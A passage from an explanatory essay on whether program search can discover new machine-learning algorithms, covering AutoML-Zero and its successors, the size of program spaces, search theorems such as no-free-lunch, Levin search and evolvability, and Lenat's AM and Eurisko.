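The evolved program beat the baselines on all four datasets, including three that the search had not used. The comparison was fair, but the baselines were weak by the standards of 2020. For example, the search space could not express convolutions, which were essential to the best image classifiers of the time.

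People also had to help after the search ended. Some evolved programs computed their learning rate from an unrelated quantity, such as the length of a vector, because it happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. The value changed on larger images, and accuracy could collapse. Real and colleagues found these lines by reading the code and replaced them with tunable constants.

### The techniques inside the best program

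The winning program is a bilinear model rather than a standard neural network, so its output depends on products of pairs of features. It makes two copies of the input, adds random noise to one and subtracts the same noise from the other, then multiplies the copies together through a matrix of weights. It computes the correct gradient for the weights, then rescales it to a fixed length before using it.

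Real and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time, retuned the program and measured how much accuracy it lost. They also identified a human precedent for each:

| Technique | Precedent | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | A textbook method against overfitting | 0.16% |
| Bilinear model | Known as multiplicative interactions | 1.46% |
| Gradient rescaled to a fixed length | Hazan and colleagues, 2015; Levy, 2016 | 1.20% |
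| Averaging of weights over training | Polyak and Juditsky, 1992; Collins, 2002 | 4.11% |

The program averages its weights in a way that a designer probably wouldn't choose. It keeps a running sum of its weights from every training step. At the end of Predict it copies this sum over the working weights, and at the start of Learn it puts the ordinary weights back. The swap has no effect in training because the two functions alternate. But Learn never runs in validation, so from the second validation example onwards the program predicts with the sum. Using the sum instead of the average multiplies every output by the same positive factor, which doesn't change which of two classes the program picks.

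So the implementation was strange, but the idea was decades old. The exact combination of techniques may well have been new in 2020, though Real and colleagues did not emphasize this. They entered the work in the Humies, annual prizes for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation, under a criterion that a rediscovery can meet. In their entry, they wrote that the aim was to "rediscover machine learning itself". It won the gold award in 2021.

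### Changing the task changes the algorithm

In a third group of experiments, Real and colleagues tested whether particular techniques appear when they are useful, rather than by chance. They started from the rediscovered neural network, changed one feature of the training task, and ran each search 30 times alongside 30 control runs.

In the first test, programs saw only 80 training examples, 100 times each, so they could easily memorise the examples instead of learning anything general. In 8 of the 30 runs, evolution added random noise just before the ReLU step, a known remedy called a noisy ReLU. The noisy ReLU appeared in none of the control runs, which had 800 examples.

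The second test limited training to 10 passes through 800 examples, while the controls had 100 passes. All 30 runs with the limit evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, but only 3 of the 30 controls did. People use the same method, called learning-rate decay, to take large steps early and small ones later. One evolved program shrank the rate by replacing it with its own arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so a rate that starts at 0.37 falls to about 0.014 after 8,000 examples.

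The third test used all ten image classes instead of two. Programs calculated their learning rate from the average of their weights in 24 of 30 runs, but in none of the controls. Real and colleagues could not explain why this helps. The method is the least familiar result in the study and perhaps the best candidate for a new idea, but without an explanation it could also be an accident of the small tasks, like the learning rates that had to be repaired by hand.

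The controls make these results more convincing than the single best program. They show that the search responds to the problem it is given, but not that it can go beyond known methods. The only two adaptations that anyone understands were already in textbooks.

### What the researchers expected next

The researchers admitted that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms" but gave reasons for optimism. The evolved program had beaten simple neural networks that were also in the search space, so the search had not just returned the most familiar answer. The search method was basic, and evolution's large lead over random search suggested that a better method might gain a lot more.

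Real and colleagues also pointed to neural architecture search, which automates the layout of networks from ready-made layers. In about two years, better search spaces had cut the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics processors to one. The researchers thought that loops or reusable functions might similarly reduce the hardware needed for AutoML-Zero, which had to discover each layer of a network separately. This comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because an architecture search can need less hardware when people build more of the answer into the search space.

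### What the successors found

The most successful direct follow-up narrowed the search space. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for reinforcement learning loss functions, supplying neural networks as components and leaving the weight updates to an existing optimizer. A search took about 72 hours on 300 processors and evaluated roughly 20,000 programs, compared with the trillion in an AutoML-Zero run.

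Starting from random programs, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a basic method in reinforcement learning. In this method, the system keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future reward from an action. After acting, it can form a better estimate *Y* by adding the reward it received to its estimate for the next step, slightly discounted because that reward comes later. The loss is (*Q* − *Y*)². The search found this formula using two training tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. With the pole task alone, it found the same formula without the discount.

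The new results came from a warm start. Beginning with DQN, a 2013 algorithm that applies this loss to neural networks, the search arrived at a variant that Co-Reyes and colleagues named DQNReg:

loss = (*Q* − *Y*)² + 0.1*Q*

The extra term penalises high estimates. For a fixed *Y*, the loss is lowest when *Q* is 0.05 below *Y*, so every update is biased towards lower estimates. This counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards. DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version of it on all the control and grid tasks in the comparison. It also did better on four Atari games, even though the search had used no tasks with images. On Road Runner, one of the four, it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the best of the three older algorithms. Those older scores came from earlier papers, and four games are a small sample.

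Co-Reyes and colleagues note that DQNReg resembles two methods published in 2020 that also adjust the estimates of a DQN-like system. Their search was therefore close to what human researchers were exploring at the time, whereas most of what AutoML-Zero discovered had been known for years or decades. DQNReg is a useful new variant, but it only adds one term to a known formula, which is far from a fundamentally new algorithm.

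A second successor, *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023), used the same elementary operations to evolve programs that control a robot and adjust when something breaks. Its hardest test was a simulated four-legged robot that loses the use of a random leg while walking. It took 20 repeats of the search to get one program that could cope with any leg failing. That program has fewer than 40 lines and 608 adjustable numbers. The two neural networks trained for comparison could not do the same, but time limits restricted them to a million training trials, so longer training might help.

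These programs adapt during use, but they are controllers for particular machines, not general methods of learning. One, which balances a pole on a cart while the physics changes, was simple enough to analyse fully. It is equivalent to a small linear recurrent network, or to a generalised form of the PID controller that engineers have long used. Kelly and colleagues have only partly explained the walking program, so it may contain something less familiar.

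Other follow-up work improved the search method. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023) studied AutoML-Zero's method of recognising duplicate programs and checked the results on data that the search had not seen. The method made the search faster and the final programs at least as good, but the study found no new learning rule. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), the study behind Lion, applied a search space similar to AutoML-Zero's to large modern networks. It searched only for the optimizer and used a warm start, so Lion was not discovered from scratch.

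In 2025 and 2026, researchers who cited AutoML-Zero as a forerunner were mostly using language models to write the programs. *RecRSI* (2026) traces this line from AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations to systems such as AlphaEvolve. *OMEGA* (2026) generates complete models for a standard machine-learning library, and it mistakenly credits AutoML-Zero's result to AlphaEvolve. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median gain of 39.8% on 17 tasks over its own version of SAC, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. The gains range from about 1% on two of the walking tasks to more than a hundredfold on two object-moving tasks, where the baseline had scored close to zero. These systems may find new algorithms, but they don't search from basic mathematics, because their language models were trained on the machine-learning literature.

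Among the successors that did not use language models, DQNReg comes closest to the goal that Real and colleagues said they had not reached, but it also falls short. None of these successors repeated the original open search with a thousand times the computing power, the experiment that would best distinguish between the three views of the ceiling.

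## How large is the space of programs, and do theorems limit the search?

If a search learns nothing from its failures, a thousand times more computing power would lengthen the programs it can cover by less than one line, because each added line multiplies the number of possible programs by more than a thousand. Theorems about search are harder to apply than this count, since they all rest on assumptions that real program searches may not meet. Some appear to prove that automated discovery must fail, and others that it must eventually succeed.

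### Counting the programs

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* gives a rough formula for the size of its search space. Each statement in its programs applies a function to some variables and stores the result, much like a line of the taxi program. With *F* functions, *V* variables, *k* arguments per function and *L* statements, the number of possible programs is about

*F*^*L* × *V*^(*k* × *L*)

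The study used 45 functions, each taking 2 arguments chosen from 6 variables, so there are 45 × 6 × 6 = 1,620 possible statements. Each extra statement multiplies the number of programs by 1,620. Picking one statement takes about 10.7 bits, or yes-or-no choices, so picking an eight-statement program takes about 85 bits.

At the top speed that Real and colleagues reported for AutoML-Zero's largest runs, their 10,000 cores would test 100 million programs per second, or about 4 × 10¹³ (2⁴⁵, or 45 bits) in five days. The times below assume this speed, so they are optimistic, since the actual total was closer to a trillion.

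| Statements | Possible programs | Bits | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 × 10¹² | 43 | 19 hours |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 53 | 3.5 years |
| 8 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 85 | 15 billion years |
| 16 | 2 × 10⁵¹ | 171 | 7 × 10³⁵ years |

A five-day run could therefore check every program as long as the taxi program's four lines, but not every program one line longer.

The formula undercounts programs because it leaves out numerical constants and the choice of which variable receives each result. Useful optimizers also need larger programs than the one in the example. AdamW, in the simplified form that the Lion search started from, has nine statements and nine variables, and there are about 10³² programs of that size. A random search of more than 2 million programs, run for comparison on a task that takes little compute, found nothing better than a program much worse than AdamW. Two million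 tests cover about 21 bits, which is enough to try every option for about two of the nine statements.

### Many programs are the same program

The raw count overstates the difficulty of the search because many programs do the same thing. The taxi program multiplies the learning rate, the error and the distance together, and it can start with any two of the three. If it starts with the learning rate and the distance, it can multiply them before or after computing the error. It can also swap the two arguments of either multiplication or of the final addition. Even without renaming variables, these choices give 32 four-line programs that behave identically.

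Longer programs also accumulate statements that have no effect on the result. In five runs of the Lion search, about 70% of the statements were redundant by the end. A sixteen-statement program with that much redundancy behaves like a five-statement one, and there are 10¹⁶ programs of five statements, compared with 10⁵¹ of sixteen. In the same runs, 89% of new candidates matched a program that had already been scored, and reusing the old scores cut the search's computation by a factor of about ten.

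These percentages describe only the programs that evolution visited, which were mostly close relatives, so they do not measure duplication in the whole space. But they suggest judging the difficulty of a search by how rare working programs are rather than by how many programs exist. If one program in a billion works, a random search needs about a billion tests on average, whether the space contains 10²⁵ programs or 10⁵¹. Good programs have duplicates too, so padding can enlarge a space without making success much rarer. The rarity that Real and colleagues measured, as few as one acceptable program in 10¹² on simple tasks, is therefore a better guide to the number of tests needed than any count of programs. The count is still useful for estimating how many tests it would take to find one particular rule when nobody knows how many equivalents it has.

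### What a good guess is worth

Testing every program in a fixed order treats them all as equally promising. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search that can do better. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the idea with two algorithms. Someone who does not know which is faster on a problem can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

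Levin extended this to all programs by giving each a fixed share of the computer's time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple variant. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. In Levin's version, a program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2 to the power −*l*. A program that needs 10 seconds and has a thousandth of the computer finishes after 10,000 seconds. In general,

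search time ≈ (running time + checking time) / prior probability

where the prior probability is the program's share. Under a uniform prior, each eight-statement program in the example has a share of one in 4.7 × 10²⁵. A million times more computing power is worth 20 bits, which is fewer than two statements.

A better prior can reduce the search far more. Suppose that some source of knowledge gives the right statement a probability of 1 in 16 at each line, instead of 1 in 1,620. Finding eight statements then takes about 4 billion tests (32 bits), which the AutoML-Zero hardware could finish in 43 seconds. That is fewer tests by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Extra computing power also adds more statements to the search, because 20 bits now cover five statements instead of fewer than two.

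Because probabilities must add up to one, a prior that makes some programs more likely must make others less likely, and those may include a strange but excellent learning rule. A search that divides its time equally between such a prior and a uniform one takes at most twice as long as it would using the better of the two alone. But this helps little if the uniform search would take billions of years. A search can realistically find an unfamiliar rule only if some available prior makes that rule reasonably likely, or if partial successes help guide the search.

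The time needed to check each candidate also matters. Levin's method suits problems such as factoring a number, where a computer can verify an answer almost instantly. A learning algorithm can't be checked that quickly, because testing it means training a model with it. One test in the Lion search took up to 20 minutes on a specialised chip. At that speed, even the 4 billion tests under the better prior would take one chip about 160,000 years.

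Levin's formula describes a search in which a failed program provides no information about where to look next. If each correct statement raised the score, the search could find and keep one statement at a time, and eight statements would take about 8 × 1,620 = 12,960 tests instead of 4.7 × 10²⁵. Real searches fall somewhere between these extremes. AutoML-Zero's flawed but useful early versions of gradient descent show that partly correct programs can score higher. How much this helps depends on the problem, which is also the point of the best-known theorem about search.

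### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. By this average, random search does as well as evolution, and a method that moves towards worse scores does as well as one that moves towards better ones.

For example, if the search space holds three programs, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, there are eight possible tables of scores. If a search tests A and gets a 1, four tables remain, and B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, as does C. A's score gives no information about the others, so any method that tests two different programs finds a 1 in exactly six of the eight tables.

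The theorem extends this to any finite search space and any finite set of scores. It assumes that the search learns about the problem only through the scores and that repeated tests of the same program do not count. It also gives every possible table of scores equal weight, which program search clearly violates. Two programs that always produce the same output must have the same score, but most possible tables would give them different scores. A short scoring routine and a fixed collection of data also determine the scores of all 4.7 × 10²⁵ eight-statement programs, whereas almost all tables of that size are too irregular for any short description.

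*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument about learning problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all long sequences have close to the maximum complexity, but such sequences are very rare in practice. The problems people want to solve share a lot of structure, so a learner that prefers simple answers can do well on them.

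Other researchers have found exceptions in program search. Poli, Graff Guerrero and McPhee (2009), in *Free lunches for function and program induction*, showed that for many practical problems and representations, some program search methods are better than others. Poli and Graff, in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, proved that the same can hold when the candidates are themselves problem-solving methods, as they are in a search for learning algorithms. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which all methods perform equally well and concludes that nobody should expect real problems to meet them.

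The theorem is still relevant. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he never meant the equal weighting as a claim about the world. He used it to show that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Real problems have structure, but a particular search may not exploit it. The evidence that evolution suits AutoML-Zero's space is the measured gap between evolution and random search, and a different space would need its own measurement.

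The theorem also has a version for learning, in which no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible data. So neither a search nor a person can discover an algorithm that is better at everything. A new algorithm has to be better on the problems people care about, as backpropagation was.

### Undecidable questions about programs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will loop, so H would be wrong about D. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or none do.

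The theorems rule out an infallible test for good learning algorithms that works for every program, on every input, with no time limit. They don't rule out a search, which needs to find only one good program and can reject some good ones by mistake. The search runs each candidate for a fixed time on fixed data and records the score, which a computer can always do, whatever the program would have done later.

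The best-known searches avoid the halting problem because their candidate programs contain no loops and so always finish. Each function that AutoML-Zero evolves runs from top to bottom. The Lion researchers tried adding loops and conditional statements in early experiments, found no improvement and left them out.

Undecidability has some practical effects. When programs can contain unrestricted loops, no method can detect every duplicate, and a time limit will discard programs that would have succeeded slightly later. A good score on a finite test also does not prove that an algorithm will work on larger problems. Human designers face the same limits. They adopted backpropagation and AdamW because these methods worked in experiments, without proof that they would train every network well.

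Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, accepts that Rice's theorem allows only trivial improvements to be proved if the proof must cover functions on infinite domains. But he considers such domains irrelevant to a machine that will handle a limited number of events in its lifetime.

### Optimal methods with impossible running times

Some theorems appear to promise success. Hutter's 2002 paper describes an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best method with a proof of correctness and speed. It starts from a formal specification, such as the textbook method for multiplying matrices, and runs three processes at once:

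- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It looks for proofs that some other program computes the same function within a stated time.
- Another 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the problem at hand.
- The remaining 80% runs whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of about five of Strassen's method, even if nobody had told it that Strassen's method exists. The bound on its running time is

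5 × *t* + *d* × (time to calculate *t*) + *c*

where *t* is the proven time limit of the best program, and *d* and *c* do not depend on the size of the input. The trouble is that *c* grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest proof takes 1,000 bits, which is less than the text of this sentence, the bound on the setup cost exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous". The same weakness affects Levin's search, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies its huge multiplicative factor as the obstacle to practical use.

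Hutter's algorithm is also unsuited to discovering learning rules, because it finds faster ways to compute a function that someone has already specified. A new learning rule computes a different function, one that produces better models. "Trains good models" is not a formal specification, and Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine addresses that objection by allowing any goal that someone can write as a formula. It formalizes the self-improving system he imagined in 1987. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. When it finds a proof that rewriting its code in a particular way would give higher expected utility than continuing unchanged, it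 makes the change. A rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is optimal in the sense that, as far as the machine's axioms allow it to calculate, a short-term gain never closes off something better. This holds because "continuing unchanged" includes searching for better rewrites, so a proof that it is best to switch now also shows that waiting for an alternative would be no better.

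The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. A Gödel machine must ignore rewrites that it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. Its first proof searcher follows Levin's rule, so the time it needs is again the running time divided by the prior probability. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown factors in universal search at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In principle, a Gödel machine could reduce this slowdown by rewriting its proof searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

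Some improvements may have short proofs. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which can be shown to be worth the small effort without calculating the exact benefit. But proving that a new optimizer will train better language models would require axioms about language, networks and hardware that are strong enough to replace the experiment, and nobody has written such axioms. The searches that have found learning rules all use experiments instead of proofs, so they aren't limited to improvements that can be proved, but they can't guarantee that a change will help.

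### When the score gives no direction

The theorem that comes closest to limiting evolutionary search concerns the information in the score. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which functions evolution could produce with realistic populations in a realistic number of generations. His model assumes an ideal response to every combination of *n* on-or-off conditions. Each candidate's fitness is how often it agrees with the ideal response minus how often it disagrees, averaged over a sample of experiences. Selection can compare these averages but has no access to individual cases. A class of functions is evolvable if evolution can get close to any member of it, from any starting point, with resources that grow polynomially with *n* (such as *n*² or *n*³) rather than exponentially (such as 2ⁿ).

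Some classes pass this test. For example, suppose that the ideal response is "on" when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and that all combinations of conditions are equally common. A candidate that always answers "on" is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Requiring condition 1 to be on cuts the errors to 3/8. Even requiring the irrelevant condition 4 cuts them to 1/2, and evolution can remove that requirement later. Evolution can reach the answer through small improvements, choosing among only about *n*² mutations at each step.

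Parity functions fail because partial progress doesn't always raise fitness. A parity function is "on" when an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are on. The exclusive-or problem that Radi and Poli used is the case with two conditions. In that problem, a candidate that copies condition 1, one that copies condition 2, and one that always answers "off" are each right in two of the four cases. All three have the same fitness, although the first two have each identified half of the subset.

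The same thing happens with 100 conditions. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that includes 49 of the right 50 conditions scores no better than one that includes none of them. More elaborate guesses do not help much, because no function can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with more than 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) parity functions. The right function scores much higher, but almost all other guesses score about the same, so their scores do little to help a search find it.

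Although parity is not evolvable, a learner that can look at individual cases can learn it easily. Each case gives one equation about which conditions belong to the subset, and slightly more than 100 random cases are normally enough to identify the whole subset using first-year university algebra.

According to *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's model if and only if a learner can learn it using only correlational statistical queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) defines such a query as a request for the approximate average of a chosen function multiplied by the target, which is the same information a fitness score provides. This restriction can be severe. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports Feldman's later result that evolution cannot reliably do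 even slightly better than guessing on linear separators if it must cope with every possible distribution of cases. Linear separators divide the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, and simple algorithms have been able to learn them for decades.

Evolution can learn more when the fitness score is more detailed. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, studied candidates that give graded answers, with fitness based on squared error instead of plain agreement. If the distribution of cases is known, evolution can then learn anything that a learner could with general statistical queries, which can ask for the average of any property of the cases and their correct answers. Feldman notes that most known learning algorithms can work with such queries. Evolution with this score is therefore roughly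 as capable as most methods that people have designed, though it still can't learn parity, which needs exponentially many queries.

AutoML-Zero's search resembles Valiant's model because it ranks programs by one overall score. However, the theorem does not limit what the evolved programs can learn. An evolved Learn function receives every example individually, so it could in principle solve parity problems that the search itself could not. The theorem also does not show that any particular learning algorithm is impossible to evolve, because it applies to classes of exponentially many possible target functions. A designer can make any single known function trivially evolvable by including it as an available mutation.

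The parity example does illustrate what a program search would miss. If a new learning algorithm needed six unfamiliar instructions and showed no benefit until all six were in place, scores alone would not lead evolution to it. A search could do better with more detailed feedback, such as results on individual examples or a record of where a training run went wrong. It could also use a series of tasks, each making the next one easier. Valiant thinks biological evolution worked this way, with earlier stages bringing later targets within reach.

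### Guarantees of eventual success

Researchers sometimes claim that a modern system will reach the best result if it runs long enough. In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) describe a language-model agent that edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the small model predicts text better. They say the agent provably converges to the best result achievable among the scripts it can reach.

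The theorem assumes that every experiment is an independent draw with at least some fixed chance of beating the current best. The agent's experiments are not independent, because it reads the results of earlier ones and trains on them. The assumption of a fixed chance also fails once the agent reaches the best script, because no other script can beat it.

The proof sketch establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that the best score never gets worse and cannot fall below zero (lower is better here), so it must converge to some value. But scores of 2.8, 2.7, 2.65, 2.625 and so on keep improving and converge to 2.6, even if a script that scores 2.5 exists. The stronger conclusion would follow if every experiment had a fixed chance of landing close to the best possible score, but random search would then have the same guarantee.

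Jain and colleagues give a bound on the number of experiments needed. For a 95% chance of success, it is about 3 divided by the probability that one experiment succeeds. Even if its proof is correct, the theorem gives no way to find that probability, and the search time depends heavily on it. If the probability is one in a thousand, 3,000 five-minute experiments take ten days on one machine. If it is one in 10¹², the search needs 3 trillion experiments, which take 28 million years.

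The system's first 101 experiments improved the score from 2.847 to 2.681, and the next 2,046 improved it by only another 0.073. The best script from the first night had a higher learning rate, two more layers, a limit on gradient size that changed gradually, and a known method for normalising part of the network. These are real gains on a small benchmark, but they do not suggest that the agent was moving towards an unfamiliar learning algorithm.

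### Where the missing bits come from

None of these theorems rules out discovering new learning algorithms by search. It would be surprising if one did, since people found backpropagation with far fewer than 10¹³ trials. Anyone who thinks a theorem about computation rules this out for machines has to explain why it does not apply to human researchers. The severe limits apply to blind search, in which either the prior or the score provides too little guidance. But no theorem shows that enough guidance exists for any particular undiscovered algorithm.

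Finding a specific eight-statement program in the example space requires 85 bits, and the largest AutoML-Zero runs could supply at most 45 through computing power, leaving a gap of 40 bits. For sixteen statements, the gap is about 125 bits. Equivalent programs, partial successes and a better prior can help close it, and so can choices made by the people who set up the search. When Real and colleagues rediscovered backpropagation, they allowed 8 operations in the nine-instruction Learn function, compared with 58 in their more open experiments. That choice alone reduced the number of possible programs by a factor of about 55 million, which would help a blind search more than having a million times as much computing power.

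## Do the chosen building blocks decide what can be found?

Designers can put knowledge into a search through its primitives, as in that example, through the form they require of a program, and through the program the search starts from. Most of these choices make an algorithm more or less likely to be found rather than ruling it out, but in a space of 10²⁵ programs, an unlikely algorithm is practically impossible to find.

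### What one extra operation is worth

AutoML-Zero's best program rescales its gradient to a fixed length. For a gradient vector *g*, basic arithmetic takes three statements to do this:

```
q = dot(g, g)    # sum of the squares
r = sqrt(q)      # length of the gradient
g = g / r        # gradient with length 1
```

Suppose a learning rule has eight statements, including these three, and the search builds programs by picking each statement at random from 1,620 possibilities. Each program has a one in 4.7 × 10²⁵ chance of being the rule. If the designers add a 46th operation that does the whole rescaling, the number of possible statements rises to 1,656, but the rule needs only six statements. The chance improves to one in 2.1 × 10¹⁹, 2.3 million times better.

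Adding the new operation makes any eight-statement program that doesn't use it rarer by a factor of only 1.19. But designers add operations they already know to be useful from existing algorithms. These additions make familiar rules easier to find and don't help with a rule based on a trick nobody has thought of, so each one makes such a rule harder to find relative to the familiar ones.

The required form can also shorten programs. AutoML-Zero supplied the loop over training examples, so no program had to contain one. A starting program affects the results more directly, because evolution tries small changes to it first. Co-Reyes and colleagues started their search from DQN, and the algorithm they found, DQNReg, differs from it by one term. The search that produced Lion likewise started from AdamW.

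### What AutoML-Zero ruled out

Some restrictions exclude an algorithm completely. Real and colleagues note that AutoML-Zero's programs could not express batch normalization, a technique crucial to the best models of the time. It rescales the output of each unit in a network using the average and spread of that output over a batch of examples. The programs received one example at a time and had nowhere to store a batch, so they would have needed loops or arrays with an extra dimension. Their memory persisted between examples, so a program could have kept a running average of past outputs, but this would only have approximated batch normalization.

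The lack of loops also made deep networks improbable. A person can write the code for one layer and repeat it ten times, but an AutoML-Zero program needs separate instructions for each layer, at least two in Predict and four in Learn, and the search has to discover every copy. Memory would soon have run out too, because the main experiments had only three slots for matrices and each update needs one of them as working space.

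The other technique that Real and colleagues mention, convolution, slides a small set of weights across an image and relies on neighbouring pixels being related. The search space had no convenient way to write this, but it would have been useless on the small tasks anyway. The random projection that compressed each photograph mixed all the pixels together, so the resulting features had no spatial arrangement.

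### AM and the fit between Lisp and mathematics

The argument that discovery programs owe their success to their building blocks goes back to AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and looked for interesting new ones, guided by 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, as well as theorems such as the unique factorization of numbers into primes.

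Lenat's assessment in *Evaluating AM* (1978) is more modest. He counted 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. The failures included an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third. Two ideas were new to Lenat, including the class of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined in 1915. AM progressed from sets to numbers, then to primes and divisibility, but not much further. Lenat conceded that the heuristics came from mathematicians and were "like compiled hindsight".

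AM's discovery of numbers shows how much its results depended on its starting concepts. AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection in which items can repeat. Following one of its heuristics, it looked for a way to make any two bags of the same size identical, and found that it could replace every item with the symbol T. A bag of two apples and a pear becomes T, T, T, which serves as the number three. Lenat later named these objects "numbers". He also wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because bags are the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

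In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave a more general explanation. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code gives "list of lists", another sensible concept. Mathematical ideas tend to be short in Lisp because the language's design has mathematical roots, so small edits to one idea often produced another. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and that its success looked rather like "a fluke". When AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits rarely produced anything useful.

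Lenat and Brown developed this into an argument for the "crucial and unique role of representation" in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Ritchie and Hanna complained in *AM* (1984) that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Haase, who was rebuilding Lenat's later program, pointed out in *Discovery Systems* (1986) that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting definitions, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both.

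The computer scientist Tom Dietterich doubted that Lisp was the reason. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), he objected that Lenat and his co-authors had by then credited or blamed the heuristics, the representation and a lack of common-sense knowledge without rigorously testing any of these explanations. He hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space full of interesting mathematics, whatever language the concepts were written in. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operations rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without editing the code of any concept. If Dietterich was right, AM's discoveries depended less on Lisp than Lenat and Brown thought, and more on the designer's choice of operations. Researchers could now test these explanations directly, because AM's source code turned up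 in a public archive in 2023 (White_Flame, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*).

### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. At first it failed, and Lenat again blamed the representation. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, often more than a page long, and edits to them almost always produced something useless. Over six years he split the blocks into many small labelled parts, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same editing operations then began to produce good heuristics. This is some of the best evidence that representation matters, although Lenat changed other things in those years and did not run a controlled comparison.

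Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of a space-war game, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as weapons, armour and types of damage, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to those most other players designed. After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had arrived at a fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missile weapons, and that fleet won the tournament.

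Eurisko's winning fleet shows that a search can end up far from its starting point. Eurisko could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes, and gradual changes, such as adding armour, brought gradual gains. However, each ship was described by about 50 parameters, so the search was mostly choosing values for a fixed set of parameters. Lenat also reviewed the results every morning and removed rules he thought were bad. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

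### Searches that fixed more of the design

Modern searches that fix more of the algorithm have often produced more useful results than AutoML-Zero, but they also exclude more:

| Search | Fixed by the designers | Found | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Ready-made layers, training by backpropagation | Better arrangements of layers | A replacement for backpropagation |
| Neural Optimizer Search | A neural network, its gradients, hand-tuned operations | New formulas for the optimizer | Learning without gradients |
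| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Neural networks, an existing optimizer | Temporal-difference learning from random programs, DQNReg from DQN | A new way to update weights |
| Lu and colleagues | A template with theoretical guarantees | A penalty that works better than PPO's | Any algorithm outside the template |

In architecture search, random search often does nearly as well as more advanced methods. Real and colleagues cite evidence for this that includes a 2019 study by Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar. Good designs must therefore be common in the search space, and the people who built that space deserve most of the credit for the designs found.

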